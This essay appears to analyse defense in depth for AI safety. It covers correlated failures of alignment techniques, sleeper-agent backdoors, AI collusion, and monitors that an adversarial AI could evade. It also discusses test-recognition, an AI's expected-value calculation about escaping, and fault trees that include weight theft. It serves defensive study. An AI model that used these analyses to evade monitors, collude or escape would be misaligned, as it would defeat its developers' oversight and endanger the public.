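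The same problem arises when one model checks another. Dung and Mai note that in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model that gives the feedback can start out as a copy of the model it trains. The shared starting point is a coupling factor, because a copy may accept errors it would have made itself. Overall agreement between two models is a poor measure of this danger, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80% of questions. The relevant measure for layering is the share of one model's errors that the other also makes, which would be 10% if their errors were independent and 100% if they always failed together.

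### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai have made the most direct attempt to work out which AI alignment techniques would fail together. They compare seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that human raters prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI model as the rater, guided by written principles.
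- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and alters it.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
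- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, trains those systems on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They then ask whether each technique would still provide safety under seven conditions:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, in money or in performance.
- Capability jumps: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps.
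- Early deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Collusion: AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Bad generalization: the good behavior a model learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

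In the table, "fails" means that they see a non-negligible chance of failure under that condition, though not a certainty.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| RLAIF | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
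| Weak-to-strong | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share almost all of their failure modes. Dung and Mai explain that all three adjust a model after the same kind of pretraining and assume that judging is easier than doing. Adding the other two to RLHF would not protect against any additional failure mode. Dung and Mai also cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor, which makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. RLHF, fine-tuning on examples of good behavior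 and adversarial training together were not enough to remove it.

The table records theoretical judgments, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory and uncertain. They didn't measure how often any technique fails or how likely any of the seven conditions is. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising parts of a defense in depth because they differ so much from training techniques. Their result is therefore evidence that training methods have gaps in common, but little evidence about whether a training method shares gaps with a locked-down computer.

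Some of the judgments are inconsistent. In the table, iterated amplification holds against early deception and collusion, but the text describes it as potentially prone to both. The text counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table has a question mark there. The discussion lists early deception as the only failure mode of representation engineering, but the table and the earlier analysis also include bad generalization. The version that Dung and Mai published in July 2026 has the same table and inconsistencies as the 2025 preprint.

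These details affect Dung and Mai's recommendations. They favor Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes, and suggest that publicly funded projects could pay for them. In the table, iterated amplification has two failure modes, the same number as representation engineering. If the text is right, it has four.

### Debate plus representation engineering

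Dung and Mai also propose combining debate with representation engineering, which they think would prevent almost all of the failure modes at a moderate cost. Whether this counts as defense in depth depends on the difference between coverage and redundancy. Layers have coverage if each known failure mode is blocked by at least one layer, and redundancy if each is blocked by more than one.

The pair covers a lot but has very little redundancy. Only representation engineering blocks capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, and only debate blocks early deception. Neither blocks bad generalization. The safety tax is the only condition that both might withstand, but neither technique can back up the other there. If debate turns out to be too expensive, developers won't use it, however cheap representation engineering is.

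For the five conditions that exactly one technique blocks, the pair is closer to a series system than to a parallel one. Suppose each technique has an independent 90% chance of working as well as the table suggests. If all five conditions arise, both techniques have to work, which has an 81% chance. If only one condition arises, only one technique matters, and the chance is 90%. Two redundant layers would give 99%. The real pair might do somewhat better, because a technique that "fails" under a condition may still work some of the time.

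The conditions can also occur together, which is a more serious problem. Debate is supposed to expose a deceptive model, but it may not work if the two debaters collude. Representation engineering isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that learned early to deceive might evade it. Models that are both deceptive and willing to collude could therefore defeat both techniques, even though each condition alone would defeat only one of them. Deceptive models seem more likely than honest ones to collude, so this combination may not be rare.

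Other combinations in the table have similar limits. Representation engineering and Scientist AI together cover all seven conditions, but again, the low cost of one doesn't make developers more likely to pay for the other. Only Scientist AI holds up against bad generalization, so no combination of the seven techniques has a backup for that condition. It is also unclear which techniques can work together. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a system learns its abilities and values in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some techniques in reserve, so that developers could switch to them if, for example, models began to resist being shut down.

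### An adversary as a common cause

Knight and Leveson chose their test inputs at random, but a system trying to get past its safeguards would not. In the earlier example, where 1% of inputs are hard, two layers fail together on 0.25% of random inputs, but an adversary that uses only the hard inputs gets past both layers 25% of the time. With three layers, the rates are 0.125% and 12.5%. The adversary acts as a common cause of failure because it always chooses the conditions under which all the layers work badly. As with the one-in-a-million overlap discussed earlier, a low rate of joint failure on random inputs does not limit how often a deliberate attack succeeds.

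A monitor's miss rate on accidental errors is weak evidence of its miss rate against a system that is trying to evade it. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the bugs that a coding model introduces by mistake. A model that wanted to plant a bug could choose one that looks like ordinary code, and if several monitors had learned from similar examples, the same bug might get past them all. But the miss rate could also be lower for deliberate bugs, because an attack may leave traces that a mistake does not, such as a plan in the model's written reasoning.

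Nuclear security has long faced this problem. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, argues that it makes little sense to call a guard force 90% effective without naming the threat, since guards who can reliably stop three attackers may have little chance against ten. US regulators therefore specify the size and abilities of the attacking force that each kind of facility must be able to defeat, and mock attackers test whether it can.

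A developer could likewise report how often a safeguard fails against an attacker with stated abilities, and test all the layers together, because separate tests would miss attacks that get past several layers. Bunn notes that mock attacks are never fully realistic because the guards know they are being tested. An AI attacker may also recognize the test and hold back, so if few attacks succeed in testing, the safeguards may be strong or the system may have been waiting.

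If two layers have no gap in common, an adversary cannot find an input that gets past both. For example, a message that misleads a monitor cannot connect a computer that has no network hardware. The adversary also has to know which inputs are hard, and until it does, the figures for random inputs are closer to the truth. The danger is greatest when the layers are similar and the adversary understands how they work.

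### Redundancy that weakens its parts

The calculations so far assume that adding a layer does not change the others. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) questioned this assumption. Experts were calling for more guards at US nuclear facilities after the September 11 attacks, and Sagan warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

One reason is that a new component can destroy the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes a passage in which Sagan considers an aircraft whose engines sometimes fail by exploding or catching fire, which disables the rest. He assumes that 40% of engine failures do this. If each engine fails 10% of the time, far more often than a real one, the chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two, 11.5% with three and 15.1% with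 four. Boeing made a similar analysis for its 777 and settled on two engines. Each added engine increases the shared risk, unlike in the beta-factor model, where extra layers never do harm because the shared risk stays the same however many there are.

With guards, the equivalent of an exploding engine is a traitor who helps the attackers, and hiring more people makes it more likely that one of them is a traitor. Bunn replies that a larger force can cope better with one. One traitor among five guards could be disastrous against three attackers, but one among twenty probably wouldn't be. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one person acting alone could cause a catastrophe.

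People may also make less effort when they know that others are on duty, which Sagan calls social shirking. In his illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplies each guard's effectiveness by a fixed factor, which shows how much the result depends on the way effectiveness declines. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

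| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.85 | Each multiplies effectiveness by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn knew of no public data showing which column is closest to reality. He thinks Sagan's is the least plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't think each one is useless. He adds that guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, so hiring more could make each one more effective.

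Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives shirking from people's incentives. Each of n people monitors a system for errors, and an error that everyone misses causes a crash, for which each of them pays a penalty B. Person i chooses a probability πᵢ of missing the error, and greater vigilance costs more. Each person therefore minimizes

π₀ × π₁ × … × πₙ × B + c(πᵢ)

where π₀ is the probability that there is an error and c is the cost of vigilance. Cheng proves that everyone becomes less careful as the team grows. Whether the team as a whole still becomes more reliable depends on how quickly the marginal cost of vigilance falls as a person relaxes. Cheng measures this by an elasticity, the percentage by which that marginal cost falls when the miss rate rises by 1%. The table gives the chance of a crash in examples where an error is certain to occur and one person working alone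 would miss it 10% of the time.

| Elasticity | One person | Two people | Three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 25% |

Extra people help only when the elasticity is above 1, because a small loss of vigilance then saves each person enough effort that they don't relax much further. When it is exactly 1, two people each miss 32% of errors and three each miss 46%, so together they still miss 10% and the crash rate doesn't change. This is the same free riding as under the sum rule, where only total effort matters. If each person kept missing 10% regardless of the others, three of them would together miss only 0.1%.

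Unlike automated monitors, the people who build and check safeguards may relax when they know other safeguards are running. An engineer who knows that two monitors have already approved code might read it less carefully. If so, the human review is not the independent third layer it was meant to be, and its miss rate from before the monitors existed no longer applies.

The way components' outputs are combined can also cancel the benefit of redundancy. NASA used three copies of logic circuits with majority voting in the Saturn V rocket's computer, which made them about twenty times more reliable than a single set on a 250-hour mission. On long enough missions, however, majority voting is less reliable than one unit. If each unit works with probability r, a majority of three independent units works with probability 3r² − 2r³, which is lower than r when r is below 0.5. Three independent monitors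 that each catch 40% of attacks would catch only about 35% by majority vote. They would catch 78% if any one of them could raise the alarm, but they would also raise more false alarms.

Finally, people may take greater risks because they trust the backup. Sagan interprets the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* this way. A joint in the booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, and the second was supposed to seal the joint if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers worried that the cold would slow the first ring. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the joint failed.

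Other researchers have attributed the launch decision to schedule pressure, or to a culture that had gradually come to accept unusual risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. In the simulation, common-mode errors, in this case insiders, made security worse as the force grew, and shirking wasted resources and worsened the insider problem. Overconfidence didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system easily damaged by a common-mode error. The simulation uses no data from real guard forces, so it can show only that the mechanisms are consistent. *Challenger* fits the pattern, since the second ring did no harm until managers relied on it in weather that affected both rings.

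## One strong barrier or several weaker ones

Every layer requires money, staff or computing power. A defender with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between one barrier that is very hard to break and several that are each easier to break.

### Hiding passwords or not storing them

Yudkowsky argues for one strong barrier in the fictional dialogue on security that MIRI published in 2017. A programmer stores users' passwords in a file so that the computer can check them, and worries that an attacker might read the file. The programmer could encrypt the file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, so that an attacker would have to steal both. But the computer still has to recover the passwords to check them, and an attacker may find a way to make it do so.

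The security professional in the dialogue asks why the programmer should stop at one key, when the programmer could encrypt that key with a second, hide the second too, and continue up to seven. The extra keys add little, because an attacker who has found the file and the first key can probably read directly from the disk, and will find the other keys the same way. Disk access is a shared cause of failure, so adding keys can't reduce the risk below the probability that an attacker gains that access, as in the beta-factor model. Extra keys may even raise the risk, because each hiding place needs its own code, and a bug in that code might let the attacker read the disk.

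A better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the output of a function that is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gains little, because the computer won't accept a hash as a password. We can then argue that the system is secure without assuming that nobody can read the file.

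Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to an AI system that improves itself. Someone told him that such a system was unlikely to become much more powerful overnight while nobody was watching. He replied that its designers shouldn't have to guess how fast it might improve. They could have it measure its own improvement and, after a set amount, suspend itself until a programmer had checked the result.

Hashing still leaves some gaps. Some users choose "password" as their password, and an attacker might read a password from the computer's memory while someone is logging in. The security professional restricts access to the file as a second line of defense, in case someone breaks the hash. She also mixes random data, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, to make weak passwords harder to guess in bulk. Yudkowsky thinks extra lines of defense can be wise if they don't make the system harder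 to understand or give attackers more to attack.

He rejects relying on several weak barriers without a strong one. In his example, an amateur encrypts a message with twenty homemade ciphers in sequence, confident that nobody could break them all. An intern at the US National Security Agency then breaks the whole stack in an afternoon. The story is invented, so it illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. It is plausible partly because one person designed all twenty ciphers and probably made similar mistakes in each. Strong barriers can also fail. Experts once trusted the hash function MD5, for example, but it was later broken.

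Designers also can't always find something like a hash. *Security Mindset*, an essay by a security tester with more than 20 years of experience, describes an organization whose website had the same flaw every year. Its programmers kept adding filters for the tester's latest attack instead of changing how the site handled text. The tester later spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of mistakes impossible, but found practical methods for only about 80% of the vulnerabilities in web applications. The essay still recommends listing known attacks, because programmers needed many examples of this flaw before they understood how to fix it properly.

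### The case for and against spreading the effort

Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, noticed that he had only ever heard people praise defense in depth, and asked when it might be a mistake. He gives several reasons in its favor:

- **Diminishing returns:** a country's thousandth nuclear warhead does much less to deter an invasion than its tenth, so the money may be better spent on something else.
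- **Varied skills:** protection against pandemics can use microbiologists, engineers and policy experts, who could not all work usefully on one layer.
- **Hidden flaws:** even code that experts have checked thoroughly may contain a vulnerability that nobody knows about.
- **Time and warning:** as in the original military idea, a layer that falls can still delay and expose the attacker.

He also points out that screening orders for synthetic DNA would miss a natural pandemic, while watching for animal diseases would miss an engineered one. This is a reason to have barriers against different threats rather than to add more barriers against the same threat.

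His main argument against layering is that an opponent above a certain strength may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Ordinary firewalls and antivirus programs won't stop government hackers who know about flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered. He thinks most AI threats are like this, because the opponent would often be a superhuman AI or a powerful state. He adds that layers make a system more complicated, that a single researcher may achieve more by working on one problem, and that some measures are much better value than others. During the Covid pandemic, for example, faster testing and approval of vaccines might have been a better investment than many of the early precautions.

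Chris Leong, a commenter, compared weak layers to six children standing in a line in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, said that safety engineers add barriers because even a great barrier may fail. On this account, they aren't choosing between many poor barriers and one good one, and adding a barrier gives them no reason to weaken the first. OscarD replied that resources are limited, so putting money into another layer often means spending less on something else.

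The engineer's point holds when a new layer uses resources that could not have strengthened the old one. For example, adding a microbiologist to a project does not weaken its software. When all the layers draw on the same budget, the best choice depends on how a barrier's strength affects its chance of holding. Hausken's formula for a component's reliability, tᵐ / (tᵐ + Tᵐ), can illustrate this. Suppose the defender has 3 units to spend on either one barrier or three independent layers of 1 unit each. The attacker brings its full strength T to every layer, because attacking one layer does not use up its skill. The table gives the chance that the defense holds.

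| Attacker's strength | One barrier, m = 1 | Three layers, m = 1 | One barrier, m = 5 | Three layers, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 88% | 99.6% | 88% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 88% | 9% |
| 4 | 43% | 49% | 19% | 0.3% |

When m is 1, a weak layer often holds by luck, and three layers are better against every attacker. When m is 5, the stronger side nearly always wins, and the single barrier is better every time. Leong's tank is an extreme case of high m. Diminishing returns would make the layers look better than they do here, because the third unit put into the single barrier would add less strength than the first.

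A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a superintelligent system, OscarD would also much prefer one strong argument that is easy to check over many vague ones. He worries that researchers may build small defensive layers and avoid the main problem because aligning superintelligent AI seems so hard. But he doesn't ask anyone to change what they work on, and he grants that arguments this strong are hard to find and that layers which fail for different reasons could be very useful even if each has only a small chance of working.

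### When layers multiply an attacker's work

Several weak layers can be much stronger than they look if an attacker has to get past all of them at once. The earlier example of a lock that clicks shows why. With three dials of ten digits each, a thief may need 1,000 trials if the lock gives no signal until the full combination is right, but only 30 if each dial clicks at its correct digit. A fourth dial would multiply the work by ten, to 10,000 trials, if the lock is silent, but would add only ten trials if it clicks.

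The lock also shows what the defender gives up by using one barrier. Suppose the locksmith can engrave only 30 digits. A single dial with 30 positions takes at most 30 trials to open. Three dials with ten digits each also take at most 30 if the thief can test each dial separately, but they take up to 1,000, about 33 times as many, if only the full combination gives a signal. Three dials are worse than one if the owner sets them all to the same digit and the thief suspects it, because ten trials are then enough.

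The value of layering depends partly on what an attacker learns from a failed attempt. If the response reveals which check blocked a request, the attacker can work out which checks the request already passes. A defender can prevent this by giving the same response whichever check was responsible, but honest users will then find it harder to understand why their requests failed. An attacker with a private copy of one layer can still test requests against that layer alone, whatever response the defender gives.

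### Dividing a budget against an attacker

Game theorists have studied how a defender should spend money when an attacker responds to the defense. *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values* (Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani, 2005) combines game theory with reliability analysis to find the best investments for series and parallel systems. Such models usually assume a single attack.

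A defender facing one well-informed attack on a series system should start with the most attractive target. Suppose an attack would succeed against three equally valuable components with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Money spent on the second or third is wasted until the first is down to 0.2, because the attacker will always choose the first. After that, the defender has to improve the first two together. In a parallel system, where the attacker has to break all three, halving any component's chance of failing halves the total risk, so the defender should choose the component for which this is cheapest.

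In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) model a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that can fight on as many as it likes. A side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort there, which is Hausken's formula with m = 1. They find that the defender's expected gain falls to zero if there are enough fronts, even when the defender has an advantage on each. The defender then sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

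How many fronts are too many for the defender depends on how much each side values the outcome. Suppose both sides face the same costs, and the defender values the system four times as much as the attacker values breaking it. With one front, the defender keeps 64% of the system's value on average after paying for the defense. This falls to 38% with two fronts, 20% with three, 8% with four and nothing with five. In a parallel system the effect reverses, and adding fronts eventually makes the attacker give up.

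Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume that whoever puts more force into a target wins it for certain, like a Hausken formula with a very high m. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can see what the other has done. As in Varian's adversary model, the result depends on what each side has at stake, but this attacker can also choose where to strike. For a defender who gains v_D from saving the system and an attacker who gains v_A from breaking it, the defender's relative strength is

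Series: α = v_D / (n × v_A)

Parallel: α = n × v_D / v_A

where n is the number of components. Extra components weaken the defender in series and strengthen it in parallel. If α is above 1, the defender expects to gain v_D(1 − 1/α), and the attacker stays away with probability 1 − 1/α. If α is below 1, the defender expects to gain nothing and leaves the whole system unguarded with probability 1 − α.

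In a series structure, the attacker strikes at most one component, chosen at random, and the defender has to guard them all. In a parallel structure, the attacker has to strike every layer or none, and the defender guards at most one, chosen at random. The best layered defense in this model is therefore one real barrier whose location the attacker doesn't know.

If the attacker could see the defense before deciding, this advantage would disappear. The defender would then have to make sure a successful attack brought the attacker no net gain. The table compares the two cases for a defender who gains 6 from saving the system and an attacker who gains 1 from breaking it.

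| Arrangement | Chance of an attack, defense hidden | Defender's expected gain, defense hidden | Defender's gain, defense visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 17% | 5 | 5 |
| Three in series | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Three in parallel | 6% | 5.67 | 5 |

When the attacker can see everything, three layers are no better than one barrier, because only the total force matters. An AI system that knows exactly how its developer has divided safety effort would be in this attacker's position. The result depends on the stronger side always winning. If weak layers sometimes hold by luck, dividing the force can still help against an attacker who sees the division, as in the columns for m = 1 above.

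People don't always attack as these models predict. In *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2017) ran laboratory experiments on both rules for winning a target. When the chance of winning depended on each side's share of the effort, the model predicted that attackers would strike every target, but they tended to concentrate on one. A defender who prepares only for attacks on every target could be making a mistake.

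Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, study many defenders instead of one. Attacks arrive with a fixed probability, and each defender can pay for protection, which lowers everyone's chance of harm, or for insurance such as backups, which reduces only its own loss. They find that a planner facing the maximum rule should usually have one defender protect itself fully and the others spend nothing. Without a planner, each defender waits for another to do it, and no stable arrangement includes any protection. The apparent support for a single strong barrier comes from the maximum rule itself, which counts only the best layer.

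Under the minimum rule, cooperation is fragile in large groups, as it was in the laboratory games. Defenders who expect someone else to drop their protection insure themselves instead, but self-insurance doesn't help against a catastrophe that would leave no one with a working backup.

Grossklags and colleagues also consider an attacker who harms only the least protected defender. Each defender then tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest, and together they usually spend more than is useful. A planner would do better to sacrifice one defender or set up a decoy computer, which can also show how attackers work.

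In the model of Böhme and Moore (2010), the defender can repair weak links after an attack. The defender faces 25 possible threats and knows what each countermeasure costs, but is unsure which attacks are cheapest to carry out. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable. The table gives their results for an asset worth $1 million when each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

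| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses built, one chance only | Rounds with an attack | Defenses built at the start, repairs allowed | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| Moderate (1) | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| High (4) | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| Very high (8) | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can make repairs saves money by building fewer defenses at first and letting attackers reveal the weak links. Something similar happened when British banks replaced signatures with PINs on payment cards. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and purchases made without the card. The banks then started to protect online payments too.

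Waiting is reasonable in this model because one attack takes only 2.5% of the asset. A developer can likewise wait and learn from a chatbot's rude answer, but not from an AI system that escapes for good. The columns for a defender with only one chance are closer to the case of an escape, though whether that defender gives up completely at high uncertainty depends on the size of the loss. Someone who stood to lose everything would be willing to pay for more defenses.

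### Why most weak links go unattacked

Most internet users appear to get through each year unharmed, though nearly everyone has some bad habit that an attacker could exploit. This would be surprising if security were only as good as its weakest link. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley try to explain it by arguing that a criminal who attacks millions of people at once faces their combined effort and needs a method that is profitable on average.

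They give the example of a criminal who uses the name of a person's dog to get into a bank account. This might work occasionally, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts are worth. If each name cost $1 to find and one in 10,000 opened an account containing $2,000, the criminal would spend $1 million to steal $200,000. People who use their dogs' names as passwords are therefore mostly safe, even though their defense is very weak.

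This kind of safety depends on attacks staying expensive. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* describes a 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and learning to exploit it. If language models make flaws much cheaper to find, thousands of little-used programs become worth attacking. In the dog example, a criminal who could find each name for 10 cents would make a profit of $100,000.

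Unlike a thief, a capable AI system trying to escape its developer's control doesn't have millions of targets to choose from. It has to get past its own safeguards, and breaking into a stranger's bank account wouldn't achieve that. A single success might also be worth far more to it than any one bank account is to a thief. Florêncio and Herley's explanation therefore gives little reason to expect such a system to leave a weak link alone. It applies better to people who misuse AI for money, since they can give up and look for an easier target.

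Even so, an AI system that considers the consequences of failure has to consider whether an attempt is worthwhile on average. Suppose it values continuing to operate under supervision at 1, escaping at 10 and being shut down at 0. Trying to escape is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10%. Safeguards that stop and expose 95% of attempts could therefore deter it, even though one attempt in twenty would succeed. Deterrence doesn't work on a system that expects its developer to replace it soon anyway, because it has nothing to lose. It also doesn't work during training if the system is free to fail millions of times.

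### Proof as the strong barrier

The most ambitious version of the single strong barrier is a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe. Williams-King, Le and colleagues support this approach with the history of memory errors in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025). In languages such as C, a program can mistakenly write outside its assigned memory, and attackers can use this to take control of the computer. These errors account for about 70% of reported vulnerabilities. Decades of patches and added protections did not stop the attacks, but languages such as Rust and Go prevent most of the errors by design.

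Williams-King and colleagues think safety training for language models resembles patching software. A model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text in the same stream, with no strict boundary between them, so blocking one attack leaves many similar ones possible. Where a failure would be catastrophic, they call for formal methods, mathematical techniques for showing that software meets its specification. They cite Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), whose proposals aim to guarantee that people keep control of even superintelligent AI.

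Great care can greatly reduce software errors even without a full proof, but it is expensive. According to Williams-King and colleagues, NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program and reduces bugs to 0.01 per thousand lines. That would be about 4 bugs in the whole program, compared with 6,000 to 20,000 at the usual rate for professional software. NASA has still lost missions worth hundreds of millions of dollars to software problems.

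The main objection to guaranteed safety is that a proof covers only its own model of the world. To prove that a system will never cause a catastrophe, someone has to describe mathematically what the system can affect, how the world responds and what counts as a catastrophe. In the password example, one could prove that reading the file of hashes gives an attacker almost nothing, and the proof would remain correct even if the attacker read a password from the computer's memory instead. A powerful optimizer would make such omissions more dangerous, because its best-scoring option might be one the model left out.

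*Security Mindset* raises the related difficulty that alignment needs formal methods for problems nobody has thought of yet. It also mentions the halting problem, the mathematical result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, especially programs written to be easy to check. It is a greater obstacle for today's AI models, which get their behavior from training and not from code designed to be provable.

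The risk from an error in a safety proof can easily exceed the risk the proof was used to calculate. Suppose the calculated chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the proof's model is wrong in some important way, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, a million times the calculated figure. Lowering that figure further would make no noticeable difference to the overall risk. Containment that worked 90% of the time when the model was wrong would reduce the overall risk to about one in ten thousand, which is a strong reason to keep a fallback behind even a proven barrier.

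Proofs are more realistic for small parts of a system. Proving that a simple program never opens a network connection without approval requires a model of the computer it runs on, but not of everything an AI might do to the world. The developer would still need another way to judge whether messages sent over approved connections were harmless.

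## Single points of failure inside layered systems

Most real systems have several layers in some places and depend on a single component in others. A car, for example, may have two brake circuits but only one steering column. To judge such a system, people need to know which combinations of failures would make the whole system fail. Engineers work this out with fault trees, which Bell Labs introduced in the 1960s to analyze a ballistic missile.

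### Gates, cut sets and path sets

A fault tree begins with the event people want to prevent, called the top event, and traces its causes back to basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Under an OR gate, any one of several events is enough to cause the event above it, which is the weakest-link structure. Under an AND gate, all of them have to happen, which is the defense-in-depth structure. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a circuit that loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail.

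Analysts can rewrite a fault tree of any size as a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but wouldn't if any one of them were missing. A minimal path set is the counterpart for success, a smallest set of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen. Ruijters and Stoelinga's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains that analysts can find the path sets by swapping the AND and OR gates and then finding the cut sets of the new tree.

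For a system with three components, A, B and C, the sets are as follows.

| Structure | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pure weakest-link | {A}, {B}, {C} | {A, B, C} |
| Pure defense-in-depth | {A, B, C} | {A}, {B}, {C} |
| Any two failures are enough | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} |

In a pure weakest-link system, every cut set has one member, while a pure defense-in-depth system has a single cut set that contains every layer. Most real systems have cut sets of several sizes.

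Cut sets can reveal a dependence that a diagram of the layers would not show. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with two processors, either of which can do the work alone. Both draw on the same power supply, so its failure alone is enough to stop the computer while it is in use, even though the processors sit under an AND gate, which looks like redundancy. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend that engineers concentrate on single failures like this one and also look for cut sets made up of identical parts, such as several valves of the same make, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all.

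### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if training gives it the wrong goals (probability 0.2), monitoring misses the warning signs (0.1) and containment fails (0.1). If these events are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002.

Now suppose that monitoring and containment run on the same servers, which fail with probability 0.01 and disable both. The tree then has two minimal cut sets. One contains the original three events, and the other contains wrong goals and a server failure. Each has a probability of about 0.002, so the shared servers double the total risk to about 0.004, although they rarely fail.

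An analyst who assessed the gates one at a time could easily miss this. With server failures included, monitoring and containment each fail with probability 0.109. Multiplying 0.2 × 0.109 × 0.109 gives only 0.0024, which is too low because the calculation treats one server failure as two independent events.

Finally, suppose that someone steals the model's weights and runs the model elsewhere, without the developer's monitoring or containment. Assume that this has a probability of 0.01 and always leads to the harm. Theft is then a minimal cut set with one member, which makes it a single point of failure. The total probability of the harm rises to about 0.014, and theft accounts for more than 70% of it.

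| Change to the arrangement | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 1.39% |
| Halve the chance that monitoring misses the warning signs | 1.30% |
| Halve the chance that the servers fail | 1.30% |
| Add a layer that fails 10% of the time, on the same servers | 1.22% |
| Halve the chance of wrong goals | 1.20% |
| Add a layer that fails 10% of the time, on separate servers | 1.04% |
| Halve the chance of theft | 0.90% |

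Every minimal path set in this tree includes preventing theft, so even perfect goals, monitoring and containment would leave a 1% chance of harm.

This result depends on the assumption that a stolen model always causes the harm. If it did so only when training had given it the wrong goals, good goals alone would prevent the harm, so theft would no longer be a single point of failure and the total would be about 0.006. But a thief could retrain the model or misuse it, so the developer can't rely on the goals it was trained with to prevent the harm.

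A fault tree can also be wrong because the analyst left something out. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a tree includes only the faults its analyst considers realistic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that for catastrophic risks from AI, people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers. In the example, an error in the structure matters more than an error in the numbers. If monitoring missed warning signs twice as often as the analyst thought, the true risk would be 1.6% instead of 1.4%, whereas an analyst who forgot about theft would put the risk at 0.4%.

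### Winning in one domain

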